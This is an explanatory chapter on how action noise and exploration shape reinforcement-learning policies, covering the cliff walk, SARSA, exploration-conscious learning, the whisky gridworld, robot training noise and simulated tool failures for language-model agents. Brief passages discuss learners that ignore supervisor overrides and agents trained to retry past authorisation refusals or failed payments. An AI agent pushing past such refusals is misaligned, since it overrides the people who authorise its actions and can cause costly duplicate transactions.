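Each step earns −1. Stepping into the cliff earns −100 and returns the learner to the start. In the original version, the learner always moves in the direction it chooses, so the only randomness comes from exploration. Under ε-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1, the learner picks one of the four directions at random on 10% of steps and takes the action with the highest estimate on the rest. On the edge row, it therefore has a 2.5% chance per step of stepping off the cliff.

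Q-learning and a similar algorithm, SARSA, differ only in how they update their estimates. If Q(s, a) is the estimate for action a in state s, the updates after a move that earns r and leads to s′ are:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · [ r + γ · max over b of Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

SARSA: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · [ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate η (eta) sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence. Q-learning assumes that the next action will be the best one available. SARSA uses a′, the action that the learner really takes next, even if exploration chose it. (The name stands for state, action, reward, state, action.)

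Suppose the learner moves east along the edge to a cell five steps from the goal. If its estimates are correct for a learner that never explores, the four actions in the new cell have these values:

| Action in the new cell | Estimate |
|---|---|
| East | −5 |
| North | −7 |
| West | −7 |
| South, off the cliff | −113 |

The estimate for the move just made is −6. Q-learning computes a target of −1 − 5 = −6, so it leaves the estimate unchanged whatever the learner does next. SARSA computes the same target if the next action is east. But if exploration sends the learner south, SARSA's target is −1 − 113 = −114, and with η = 0.1 the estimate drops from −6 to −16.8. SARSA's target averaged over all four next actions is −8.8, which is 2.8 lower than Q-learning's.

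One row higher, the same calculation lowers the target by only 0.1, because a random step south lands on the edge row and brings no extra penalty. Ten edge cells at 2.8 each add up to far more than the two extra steps of the higher route. SARSA therefore learns to stay away from the edge, whereas Q-learning learns to walk along it.

Without exploration, the edge route would score −13 and the route one row up −15. With 10% exploration, they average about −50 and −21. Q-learning has correctly learned the best policy without exploration, but it falls repeatedly because it keeps exploring.

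### When exploration fades

Q-learning is called off-policy because it learns the value of a different policy from the one it follows. SARSA is called on-policy because its estimates include the effects of its own exploration.

SARSA's margin therefore depends on the exploration rate. In the corridor, the detour became worthwhile at a slip probability of about 0.002 per step. The cliff walk has the same ten exposed cells, and its detour also takes two extra steps. Exploration sends the learner south with probability ε/4, so the detour becomes worthwhile at an ε of about 0.8%. Below that, the edge is the better route even for a learner that allows for its exploration. If ε shrinks to zero slowly enough for the learner to keep trying every action, SARSA ends up with the same policy as Q-learning.

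The textbook section *On-Policy Learning* gives an example where the switch happens at a much higher rate. From the first state, going up is the best move for a learner that never explores, but it leads to a place where a random step is dangerous.

| Algorithm | Value of going right | Value of going up | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 19.48 | 23.28 | Up |
| SARSA, 10% exploration | 13.04 | 13.95 | Up |
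| SARSA, 20% exploration | 9.27 | 7.90 | Right |

The Q-learning values in the first row are the same at any exploration rate. *On-Policy Learning* recommends SARSA for a learner that will keep exploring after deployment, and Q-learning for one that trains offline and then stops exploring. A designer who wants the finished policy to keep SARSA's margin cannot let exploration fade during training, as programmers often do.

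### Finding the best policy for a learner that explores

Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, define exactly what a learner should look for if its exploration never stops. Let π₀ be a fixed policy, such as choosing at random, that takes over with probability α on each step. The exploration-conscious policy is the policy π with the highest expected return when the learner follows

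(1 − α) · π + α · π₀

The learner cannot change α or π₀. It can only choose what to do on the remaining steps.

Shani and colleagues prove that this problem is the same as finding an ordinary optimal policy in a changed decision process. Its rewards and transition probabilities are

r_α(s, a) = (1 − α) · r(s, a) + α · r₀(s)

P_α(s′ | s, a) = (1 − α) · P(s′ | s, a) + α · P₀(s′ | s)

where r₀ and P₀ are the average reward and transition probabilities when π₀ chooses the action. If the policy chooses a, then a takes place with probability 1 − α, and an action from π₀ takes place otherwise. The formulas average the two cases. Following π in the changed process therefore has the same expected return as following the mixture in the original one.

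The rewards have to change as well as the transitions because a reward may depend on the executed action. For example, if moving has an effort cost, a learner that chooses to wait still incurs it whenever π₀ makes it move.

The second term in each formula doesn't depend on a, so exploration lowers the value of every action in a state in the same way. This changes how good each state is to be in. A cell on the cliff edge loses value because a random action there can bring a large penalty, so the learner avoids it. Exploration can't make aiming at a hole the safest choice, the way the sideways slips on the frozen lake did.

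Once the learner has found this policy, reducing α never makes the policy perform worse. On the cliff walk, the route one row farther from the cliff than the edge route improves from −21 with exploration to −15 without it, although the edge route would then score −13. The guarantee doesn't extend to robots that explore by adding Gaussian noise to a continuous action. Shani and colleagues prove that for some tasks, reducing that noise lowers the return of a policy that was optimal at the original noise level.

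They also bound how much return the learner can lose compared with an optimal policy that never explores:

αD / (1 − γ) + 2(1 − α)γδ / (1 − γ)

D is the largest loss that a single action from π₀ can cause if the learner behaves optimally afterwards, and δ is the largest error in the learner's value estimates. In the edge cell five steps from the goal, a random action loses 28 on average. As α grows, the first term increases because the learner explores more and incurs more such losses, while the second shrinks because it acts on its faulty estimates less often.

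### Results with exploration-conscious learners

Shani and colleagues built two versions of Q-learning that look for this policy. The first still records the executed action but replaces the maximum in the update with

(1 − α) · max over b of Q(s′, b) + α · (average of Q(s′, b) under π₀)

The second version records the action that the policy chose, even when exploration replaced it, and treats exploration as part of the world.

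They first tried both versions on a cliff maze with a narrow passage. Reaching the goal on the far side gave a reward of 1, falling gave -1, and the first few cells above the cliff gave a tiny reward. With 30% exploration, both versions improved faster than Q-learning, but the policy they were looking for stays on the near side and collects the tiny rewards instead of going through the passage, much as the learner on the narrow bridge turned back when the noise was too high. Reducing exploration to 10% in and around the passage lessened this problem, but it required knowing in advance where a random step would do the most harm.

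The next tests used five Atari games in which one wrong action can end a run. The learners explored on 1% of steps in training and 0.1% in testing. The table gives average test scores with 90% confidence intervals for a standard deep Q-learning program and the two new versions.

| Game | Standard | Executed action recorded | Chosen action recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 402 ± 14 | 390 ± 5 | 392 ± 5 |
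| Fishing Derby | −37 ± 15 | −19 ± 34 | −3 ± 19 |
| Frostbite | 1,720 ± 191 | 1,638 ± 292 | 2,686 ± 278 |
| Q*bert | 15,627 ± 497 | 15,780 ± 206 | 16,082 ± 338 |
| River Raid | 9,049 ± 443 | 9,491 ± 802 | 12,846 ± 241 |

Recording the chosen action clearly raised scores in Frostbite and River Raid. The other new version's intervals overlap those of the standard program in every game. In theory, both new versions have the same best policy, so allowing for exploration cannot fully explain the larger gains, and something about how the higher-scoring version learns must also help.

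The version that recorded the chosen action scored higher in training than the standard program on all six simulated robot tasks with Gaussian exploration noise. In testing, it scored 4,579 on one running task, compared with 2,729 for the standard program, but it scored slightly lower on a hopping task (3,037 compared with 3,099). These experiments measured return, not distance from danger, so only the cliff maze shows directly that the learners became more cautious.

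### How G-learning avoids the cliff

An off-policy learner can also keep away from the cliff without estimating the effects of its exploration. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, designed G-learning to correct a different fault. Early in training, Q-learning's estimates are inaccurate, and the best of several inaccurate estimates tends to be too optimistic. G-learning avoids committing to one action too soon by penalizing departures from a simple random policy, a method closely related to an entropy bonus.

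The algorithm works with costs instead of rewards, so lower values are better. If c is the cost of the latest step, its update is

G(s, a) ← (1 − η) · G(s, a) + η · [ c − (γ/β) · log Σ ρ(b | s′) · exp(−βG(s′, b)) ]

where ρ is the random policy, the sum runs over the possible next actions b, and β sets how firmly the learner may commit. When β is close to zero, the expression with the logarithm becomes the average cost over all the actions. When β is very large, it becomes the lowest cost, and G-learning turns into Q-learning. Fox and colleagues raise β steadily during training.

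The edge cell five steps from the goal has action costs of 5, 7, 7 and 113. The cell directly above it has costs of 6, 6, 8 and 8. Applying the formula to these figures, without discounting, gives the following costs:

| β | Edge cell | Cell above it |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 33 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 6.1 |

At low β, the edge cell looks worse because the learner has to rule out the step south, which carries a large penalty. One row up, it can act almost at random. As β rises, the penalty for ruling out an action shrinks and the edge becomes attractive again.

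Fox and colleagues tested this on a cliff walk with 10% exploration, where each step cost 1 and a fall cost 5. Over the first 250,000 steps, G-learning avoided the cliff even better than Expected SARSA, a variant of SARSA that averages over the possible next actions instead of using a single one. By then β had reached only 0.25, so the algorithm was still far from ordinary Q-learning.

G-learning's margin depends on β, and its update doesn't include the exploration rate, so doubling the exploration rate would cause more falls near the edge without making the final policy more cautious.

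### Recording the intended or the executed action

What the program records also matters when the noise comes from a faulty motor or from random moves that the designer added.

Suppose a learner on the cliff edge chooses east, but a fault moves it south and it falls. The program can record either of these experiences:

- Executed action: "I went south and lost 100."
- Intended action: "I chose east and lost 100."

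If the program records the move actually made, the fall lowers the estimate for south, which was already very low. The estimate for east changes only when the learner really goes east, which is safe, so more faults don't make east look any worse. If the program records the move the learner chose, some of the experiences stored under east end in a fall, which lowers the estimate for east.

Langlois and Everitt (2021) generalize this result in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They extend the Markov decision process with a rule that determines which action takes place, given the policy and the state. They prove that Q-learning converges to the values of the world without that rule if it records executed actions and keeps trying every action in every state. The learner therefore ends up with the policy that would be optimal without the noise, however often the noise pushes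 it off the cliff.

To get a wider margin from Q-learning, a designer should therefore add random moves after the program has recorded its choice. In Gymnasium's optional slippery cliff, the slips happen inside the simulated world. The program records only the direction it chose, so Q-learning learns that choosing east beside the cliff is dangerous. Exploration usually happens before the program records the action, which is why Q-learning walks along the edge in the original version.

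Changing the record works only if the change to an action depends solely on the state and the action the policy chose there. If it also depends on what the policy would do in other states, no ordinary set of transition probabilities can represent it.

### The whisky grid

One test environment makes the noise a consequence of the learner's own choice. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small safety tests, a learner has to walk to a gold coin, and a bottle of whisky lies on the way. Drinking it earns a small reward but raises the learner's exploration rate to 0.9, so most of its later moves are random and it takes much longer to reach the gold. (The grid is still in use. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes the whisky to its agent only as an "item" worth 5, leaving it to find out the effect by experience.)

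Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms on a smaller version, four cells wide and two high.

```
A  W  .  G
.  .  .  .
```

The learner starts at A and can walk through the whisky at W or take the lower row around it. After drinking, a random move replaces the chosen one 90% of the time. Random moves on such a small grid would often reach the goal by luck, so Langlois and Everitt made most of them go left or down. A drunk learner that always chooses right goes right only 19% of the time and left 36%.

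All the algorithms that stored actions recorded the executed ones. The final policies were the same in every training run:

| Algorithm | What it uses to judge a policy | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best next action | Yes |
| Virtual SARSA | A next action drawn from the policy, before any change | Yes |
| Empirical SARSA | The next action that really takes place | No |
| Evolution strategy | The total return of whole runs | No |

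Q-learning drinks the whisky because it values the cells beyond it as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold. More training doesn't correct this, because Q-learning attributes the result of each random move to the random action instead of the chosen one. Empirical SARSA includes the random moves in its estimates, so it gives the cells beyond the whisky lower values and goes around. The evolution strategy makes small changes to a policy and keeps those that raise its total return. Drinking lowers that return, so the strategy can learn to avoid the whisky without identifying the cause.

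Whether a learner drinks the whisky depends on whether its estimates include the changes to its actions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* had explained the difference by whether an algorithm is on-policy, but virtual SARSA is on-policy and still drinks the whisky. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning and virtual SARSA would also avoid the whisky if they recorded the intended action.

Empirical SARSA allows for changes to later actions but chooses the current one as if it were certain to take place. This does no harm in the whisky grid, because the danger lies several steps ahead.

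In a one-step test, the learner chooses among three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, but the environment is most likely to execute the actions that the policy makes least likely. Q-learning and both kinds of SARSA always chose the action worth 1, so the environment mostly executed the other two, and these algorithms averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to favour the worst action and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes actions more likely if high returns follow them, did worst, averaging −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave a full analysis of REINFORCE to later work, so their results don't establish how algorithms of that type generally respond to noise.

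The same distinction applies when a human supervisor overrides a learner's actions, because an algorithm that ignores the overrides has no incentive to prevent them.

### Noisy regions without a hazard

An algorithm may include the noise in its estimates and still settle on the wrong side of a noisy region. *A study of first-passage time minimization via Q-learning in heated gridworlds* (Larchenko, Osinenko and colleagues, 2021) separated noise from danger by using grids with no hazard states. In "heated" cells, up to three random steps follow each of the learner's moves, while moves elsewhere go as intended.

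In the main experiment, the learner crosses a 10 × 10 grid from one corner to the opposite one, with a reward of −1 per step and 100 at the end. A wall leaves two equally long routes, one of which runs through a heated region. The other route always takes 18 steps and is faster on average than the heated one.

The Q-learners' route depended mostly on the learning rate. At a rate of about 0.09, nearly all went through the heated region. At rates above 0.4, most took the steady route after 300,000 training steps. The noise, rewards and optimal policy were the same in both cases. SARSA, Expected SARSA and Double Q-learning (a version of Q-learning designed to reduce overoptimistic estimates) showed the same pattern, though SARSA was unstable at high rates.

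Larchenko and colleagues think that slow learners are drawn to noise because it helps them explore. Early in training, random pushes carry a learner to the goal sooner, and it then sticks with the route that worked. At a learning rate of 0.1 and the highest noise level, learners took 5 million training steps to switch to the steady route. With completely random exploration throughout, learners reached a similar policy after 50,000 steps.

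A high learning rate has the opposite effect. At η = 0.9, the latest outcome makes up 90% of the estimate, so estimates keep fluctuating in a noisy region but remain stable on the steady route. Lowering the rate during training, the usual way to make estimates settle, left the learners in the heated region.

In a simpler experiment, the learner starts in the middle of a row of 41 cells and can leave at either end. The right half is heated. Larchenko and colleagues added a current near the right-hand end that sometimes pushed the learner back, which made leaving on the left faster. With one random step per move, 10% of learners still went right when it took 9.5% longer, compared with 42% when there were three random steps per move and going right took 9.2% longer. Stronger noise made the mistake harder for learners to detect. Starting with fully random exploration and gradually reducing the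 randomness largely solved the problem for Q-learning but helped Double Q-learning much less.

A similar artefact can produce too much caution beside a real hazard. Suppose slips are so rare that walking along a cliff edge is better by 2 than taking another route, but the learner falls and loses 100. With a learning rate of 0.1, the fall lowers its estimate for the edge by about 10, so it switches to the other route. It would need about 16 safe attempts at the edge to raise that estimate above the other route's. Those attempts can now come only from exploration, and if exploration picks the edge on 2.5% of visits, they will take about 640 visits. With a learning rate of 0.01, the same fall lowers the estimate by only about 1, and the learner stays on the edge.

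## What training with added noise costs, and whether the caution lasts

Some noise comes from the environment where the learner will be used, such as from ice beside a cliff or wind on a bridge. Designers also add noise that exists only in training, either to make the learner more cautious than that environment requires or because they expect it to be rougher than their simulator. The learner then finds the best policy for the training environment but has to act in a different one.

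### Training for the wrong amount of noise

In the corridor, where each step costs 1 and a fall costs 100, training with a slip probability of 0.01 produces a policy that takes the detour. If the real corridor has no slips, the detour costs 12 per run and the edge route would cost 10, so the policy wastes 2 on every run. The waste is larger on the narrow bridge, where a policy that learned to turn back under the default noise collects 1 at the near exit even when it could cross safely and collect 10.

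Training with too little noise can be worse than training with too much. A policy trained without slips walks along the edge of the corridor. If the real slip probability is 0.01, its average penalty is about 20 per run, 8 more than for the detour, and at 0.02 it is about 30. A policy trained with noise takes the detour, which adds 2 per run if there are no real slips. A designer who thinks the real slip probability is either zero or 0.01 should therefore train with noise if the chance that it is 0.01 is above 20%.

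The aiming problem gives a similar answer for errors that vary in size. As before, the penalty is 1 for each unit of margin and 100 for landing past the boundary.

| Noise in training | Margin learned | Expected cost if the real σ is 1 | Expected cost if the real σ is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 11.4 |
| σ = 2 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| σ = 40 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Training with twice the real noise raises the cost from 3.0 to 4.9, while training with half the real noise raises it from 5.6 to 11.4. A designer who is unsure of the real noise level should therefore train with somewhat too much noise rather than too little. Far too much noise is harmful, because a policy trained at σ = 40 aims at the boundary itself and so lands past it on half of its attempts, even when the real noise is lower.

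Training with noise in the wrong direction can be worse than training with none. Suppose a second cliff runs along the far side of the corridor's upper row, and training includes only slips to the south. The learner moves to the upper row, right beside the second cliff. If the real slips go north, with a probability of 0.01 on each step east, its route incurs an average penalty of about 22 per run, compared with about 10 for the edge route.

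The kind of noise matters too. A learner trained with 10% sideways slips keeps one row of margin, but it needs two if the real disturbance is a push towards the cliff at the same rate.

### Whether the margin survives further learning

A policy that no longer changes keeps its safety margin whether or not the margin is needed, but a program that continues to learn may lose it.

If a program plans its route from an estimated slip probability and saw 100 slips in 10,000 training moves, its estimate is 0.01. Each further move without a slip lowers the estimate, which reaches 0.002 after 40,000 such moves. At that point the edge route is better again, so the program returns to it. This is correct, since the slips have stopped. A program that gives recent moves more weight will return sooner.

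A Q-learner can stay cautious for much longer. Like the learner that avoided the edge after one unlucky fall, it can correct its low estimates for the edge cells only by exploring there. How long the caution lasts then depends mostly on the exploration rate and the learning rate, which the designer probably chose for other reasons. (SARSA may stay on the upper row even after correcting its estimates, if it keeps exploring.)

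A designer who wants the margin to last can stop the learning when training ends, but then the policy cannot adapt to changes such as a worn motor or a new obstacle. The designer can instead keep adding noise while the learner works, but on a real robot this means deliberately disturbing some of its moves beside a drop.

### Accidents during training

A learner without a model can learn about slips only by experiencing them. To estimate how many falls this takes, suppose it compares the corridor's two routes by their average cost. At p = 0.01, the detour's average cost is about 8 lower, but the edge route's cost has a standard deviation of about 29 between runs. Estimating the edge route's average cost to within a standard error of 4, half the difference between the routes, takes about 54 runs, and the learner will fall in about five of them.

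The closer the two routes are in value, the more falls it takes to tell which is better. At p = 0.003, the detour is better by only about 1, and meeting the same standard of evidence takes more than 1,100 runs and about 34 falls. Without slips, one run along each route would be enough.

Those falls use up only computing time in a simulator, but on hardware they break things. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) therefore tries to reduce the number of falls in training. Even without added noise, the paper's simulated two-legged runner, HalfCheetah, fell about 3,900 times while training with PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. A four-legged body called Ant fell about 37,600 times.

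Daneshmand and colleagues' method switches to a separate recovery controller whenever the body leaves a safe region around its upright posture. To test the method under noise, they retrained HalfCheetah with random errors added to every action, including the recovery controller's. The table gives averages and standard deviations over ten training runs.

| Standard deviation of the action noise | Reward | Falls in training |
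|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,609 ± 1,062 | 164 ± 211 |
| 0.05 | 4,212 ± 587 | 182 ± 267 |
| 0.10 | 2,813 ± 981 | 388 ± 329 |
| 0.20 | 1,863 ± 542 | 1,659 ± 1,807 |

At a noise level of 0.05, the differences are well within the variation between runs. At 0.10, reward is clearly lower, by 39% compared with no noise. The average number of falls more than doubles, but this increase is less certain because the counts vary so much. At 0.20, the method breaks down. Daneshmand and colleagues attribute this to the noise being about as large as the recovery controller's own actions. Random errors can therefore disable a safety device as well as disturb the learner it protects.

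The researchers measured the reward with the noise still on, so the table doesn't distinguish a worse policy from a good one whose moves were disrupted by noise. It also doesn't show whether the runner became more cautious. Fewer falls would not have proved this, because some failed HalfCheetah policies in the same study barely moved and so had little chance to fall.

### When training without noise works better

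*The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) found that learners tested in a noisy world often do worse when trained with the same noise than when trained without it. The name refers to tennis players who practise indoors, without wind, before an outdoor match.

Researchers built 60 variants of simplified Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout games and trained agents with Q-learning and SARSA for 1,000 games each, averaging every result over 500 agents. Some agents trained in the same noisy game used for the test, while others trained in the quiet original and met the noise only in the test. In many variants, the agents trained in the quiet game earned more reward in the test. The same happened when the test game differed in ways a player would notice, such as ghosts that teleport.

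No policy can earn more in the noisy game, on average, than the best policy for that game. The advantage of training without noise must therefore come from how the agents learned, with noisy training leaving them further from the best policy. To see whether exploration explained this, Bono and colleagues counted, for each variant, the state-action pairs that only one of the two kinds of agent had tried. Agents trained without noise tended to do as well or better when both kinds had explored much the same pairs, but agents trained with noise tended to win when their exploration differed a lot. The link is modest, with rank correlations of magnitude 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong, where 1 would be a perfect match.

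The kind of noise also helps to explain the result. Bono and colleagues added random numbers to the game's whole table of transition probabilities, so the game could jump to states that no legal move would reach. In an idealised version, the game makes a random jump with probability κ (kappa), and where it lands doesn't depend on the present state or action. If the reward depends only on the present state and action, the Bellman equation becomes

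V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ(1 − κ) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ] + γκV̄

where V̄ is the average value of the states that the jumps lead to. The factor 1 − κ acts like a stronger discount. The last term is the same in every state where the game continues, so it acts like a constant reward or charge on each step.

Neither change makes one cell riskier than its neighbour. A jump is as likely beside a ghost as on the far side of the maze, so this noise gives the learner no particular reason to keep its distance. A learner trained without the noise can therefore learn nearly the right policy with fewer distractions. Beside a cliff, by contrast, a slip is dangerous in one row and harmless in the next, and a learner trained without slips would learn to walk along the edge. Bono and colleagues measured reward, not distance from the ghosts, so their results aren't evidence against using training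 noise to make a learner keep a safe distance from hazards.

In earlier experiments for *MDP Playground*, Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019) used random worlds with eight states, where a chosen share of moves ended in a random wrong state. Noise on just 2% of moves clearly slowed learning in three deep-learning algorithms. The damage was smaller when the researchers turned the noise off and tested the finished policies. One algorithm, A3C, sometimes did better after training with noise than after training without it.

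They suspect that A3C explored too little on its own and that the noise made up for it. They also saw noise help in some Atari games, and point out that a small amount of noise works almost like random exploration. A designer may therefore conclude that the noise made the agent cautious when it only corrected a badly tuned exploration rate.

### Random pushes and varied physics in robot training

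Robot designers train in simulation largely because a simulated fall damages nothing. The simulator never matches the real machine exactly, so they disturb the simulated robot or vary its physics and hope the policy will work on the real one.

Pushing a robot during training can also teach it to regain its balance. A learner gets practice only in the states it visits, and a push puts the robot in awkward postures from which it has to recover. After training, it may correct its mistakes better even if it walks just as close to a ledge as before.

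*Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes a typical training setup for a four-legged robot, with 4,096 simulated copies running at once. Every 10 to 15 seconds, the program pushes each copy by resetting its body's velocity to a random value of up to 1 metre per second in either direction. The policy is meant to work on the real robot with no further training. Training also uses uneven ground and a learned model of the motors, and transfer was difficult before the motor model was added, so the robot's success doesn't show how much the pushes contributed.

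A better test is to remove the disturbance and train again. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) does this for a drone that flies through narrow gaps. It shows flights that failed after the drone was trained without individual components, such as a random force on the drone. A narrow gap leaves as little room for a margin as the one-cell bridge did, so any benefit of the force probably comes from better corrections.

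Disturbances in training don't always help. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) tested a policy trained with an established method's random perturbations. The tests left out those perturbations, which would be absent on a real robot, but kept the sensor noise and external pushes. The policy did worse than one trained with ordinary variation in the physics. The paper suggests that the method applied its perturbations inconsistently in training, which created a harmful mismatch with the tests.

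The clearest case of excessive caution comes from training with varied physics instead of disturbed moves. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a 19 kg two-legged robot with a 15 kg load and, separately, on a slippery floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25. The table gives success rates in simulation.

| Training | With the load | On the slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
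| Narrow range: loads up to 3 kg, friction from 0.4 to 1.2 | 3% | 54% |
| Wide range: loads up to 20 kg, friction from 0.05 to 1.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Wide range, with a policy that infers the conditions from recent movements | 70% | 95% |
| Narrow range, then further training for the actual conditions | 97% | 99% |

The robot trained on the wide range sank into a deep crouch and walked on its knees. This kept it stable under every load and on every floor used in training, but Dai and colleagues counted it as a failure because the task was to walk upright. A policy that cannot tell which conditions it faces has to use one gait for all of them.

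The policy that inferred its conditions could stand up because it did not have to prepare for all of them at once. Its caution still made it use more power. With the load, its joints used an average of 134 watts, compared with 88 watts after training for the actual conditions.

Training for a single estimate can fail when the estimate is wrong. Dai and colleagues also estimated the load and friction from recorded movements and trained a policy in a simulator with those values. The policy succeeded 96% of the time with the load. But they estimated the friction at 0.89 when it was actually 0.25, and the policy never succeeded on the slippery floor.

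For the further training, they collected about 30 minutes of data under the actual conditions, used it to correct a learned model of the robot's movements, and continued training inside that model. On the real robot, the resulting policies succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on an oiled surface, while the narrow-range policy failed every time.

This shows that the crouch was unnecessary under these conditions, but not how quickly such caution fades. The further training began with the narrow-range policy, which had never learned to crouch. Measuring the fading would require training the crouching policy further with a fixed load on a dry floor and recording how its posture changed.

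### Simulated tool failures

For a language-model agent, the counterpart of a slip is a failed tool call. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan trips by looking up information such as flights and accommodation. During training, a set share of tool calls returned a message that the tool was not available. In the final test every tool worked, so any loss of performance came from what the model had learned.

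After training with failure rates of up to 5%, the model planned trips about as well as after training without failures. At 10%, learning was slower and less stable, and the success rate fell significantly. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of successful attempts to learn from. Their demonstrations for this task contain about nine tool calls each, and over nine calls, a 5% failure rate disrupts 37% of attempts and a 10% rate disrupts 61%.

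Training on faulty inputs can also help with failures that the agent didn't see in training. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, trained a model of the same size on nearly 4,000 tasks with misspelt requests, duplicate tool names or misleading tool descriptions. This did not measurably reduce its accuracy on clean tasks, which was 64.3%, compared with 63.8% for the same method with clean training data. They then tested it on tasks where the first tool call always returned an error, such as a timeout, which none of its training tasks had included. These errors lowered the accuracy of the model trained on clean data, and the model trained on faulty inputs recovered about 27% of that loss.

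Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep trying. Their scoring rewards this, giving a model full credit if it retries with the correct tool and none if it gives up. One of the simulated errors is a refusal of authorisation. A model that stops at this error scores zero, although an agent that met such a refusal in an office should perhaps stop and ask someone.

Other methods teach recovery more directly. *PALADIN* (2025) inserts seven kinds of failure into recorded examples of tool use and has a stronger model write a recovery for each. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) turns the agent's own errors into new training examples. In an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the error recovery rate by 5.7 percentage points and overall accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75%. Both figures measure whether the agent finishes its task, and an agent could improve them by becoming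 bolder.

Whether a retry is safe depends on what the failed call did. Suppose an agent sends a payment and the tool times out. Completing the payment is worth 5, paying twice costs 100, and r is the probability that the payment went through before the timeout. Retrying is better than stopping only when

5(1 − r) > 100r

which means that r must be below about 4.8%. If failed calls in training never have any effect, r is always zero there, and the agent learns that it should always retry.

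*Bench2Robust* (2026) tests more than persistence, because only some of its simulated failures call for a retry. Others call for a different tool or have no workable solution. To teach caution about payments, a designer would also need simulated calls that succeed but report an error, with a penalty for repeating the action. The agent would then have a reason to check the account before trying again.

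## Other meanings of caution and the methods that aim at them

In the corridor at p = 0.001, the risk-neutral learner walks along the cliff edge and falls on about 1% of runs. Many people would call that reckless, and several precise definitions of caution rule it out. Each definition has its own algorithms.

### Stricter criteria on the same corridor

If a fall ends the run, the edge route costs 10 when the learner survives and about 105 when it falls. The detour costs 12, or 14 if the learner slips down a row and climbs back up.

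A risk-averse learner gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. It can do this by judging a route by the average of its worst 1% of runs, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). On the edge, nearly all of those runs are falls, so the average is about 105, compared with about 14 on the detour. This learner therefore takes the detour.

The 1% level is much stricter than it needs to be here. If the learner averages over the worst share β of its runs, where β is at least 1%, the edge costs about 10 + 1/β, so the detour is better for any β below roughly one half. At the 1% level, the learner leaves the edge at a slip probability of 0.00002, compared with 0.002 for a risk-neutral learner. Raising L from 100 to 10,000 would make a risk-neutral learner switch at the same point.

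But a larger hazard penalty can't always replace risk aversion. Given a choice between a certain reward of 5 and a coin toss for 12 or nothing, a risk-neutral learner takes the toss, which is worth 6 on average. A learner that optimizes only for its worst 1% of outcomes takes the 5. Changing the penalty L doesn't affect this choice because it involves no hazard state.

Exponential utility is a smoother kind of risk aversion. It scores a route by

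(1/θ) · ln( average of exp(θ · cost) )

where θ (theta) sets the degree of risk aversion. Marthe and colleagues' entropic risk measure is the same quantity. When θ is close to zero, the score is the ordinary average cost. At θ = 0.05 the edge scores 26 and the detour 12, and the learner switches to the detour at about θ = 0.015. Unlike risk-neutral learners, this one changes its behaviour if the designer multiplies every reward by 10, because that has the same effect as multiplying θ by 10.

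A designer can also cap the chance of a fall, at 0.5% for example, and maximize the average return within that cap. The agent then can't always take the edge, but it can still choose a route at random at the start of each run. If it takes the edge on half the runs, the chance of a fall is 0.5% and the average cost is about 11.5. That is lower than the detour's 12, so the optimal policy accepts the full 0.5% risk.

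Worst-case planning ignores some or all of the probabilities. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines the standard version as looking for the policy with the highest expected return under the least favourable of a set of possible worlds. If the designer knows only that p lies between 0 and 0.01, the planner plans for 0.01 and takes the detour, even though the true value is 0.001. If the range stops at 0.0015, the planner stays on the edge.

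A stricter version is based only on the worst run. It needs a limit on the number of slips, because otherwise slips could knock the learner off the upper row every time it climbed back, and the worst run would never end.

| Criterion at p = 0.001 | Edge | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 11 | 12 | Edge |
| Average cost of the worst 1% of runs | 105 | 14 | Detour |
| Exponential utility, θ = 0.05 | 26 | 12 | Detour |
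| Chance of a fall, capped at 0.5% | 1% | Almost 0% | Edge on half the runs |
| Average cost at the worst p up to 0.01 | 19 | 12 | Detour |
| Worst single run with at most one slip | 110 | 14 | Detour |

Movement noise can't produce any of these preferences, because the learner still minimises its average cost. Training at p = 0.01 moves it to the upper row, but it would still take the coin toss if offered it.

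Designers can also combine criteria. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a policy to keep the probability of failure within a cap, whatever transition probabilities an adversary picks from a given set. If the slip probability can be anything up to 0.001, always taking the edge breaks a 0.5% cap, because the adversary can pick 0.001.

These criteria are harder to learn from experience than an average. Of 1,000 runs along the edge, only ten are in the worst 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy's chance of falling is below 0.5% takes about 600 runs without a fall.

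### An adversary that acts some of the time

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) combines worst-case planning with something very like movement noise. In its first criterion, an adversary chooses the action with probability α on each step and picks whatever harms the learner most. This is the exploration-conscious problem with the adversary in place of the random policy, and the learner again looks for the policy with the highest expected return under the mixture.

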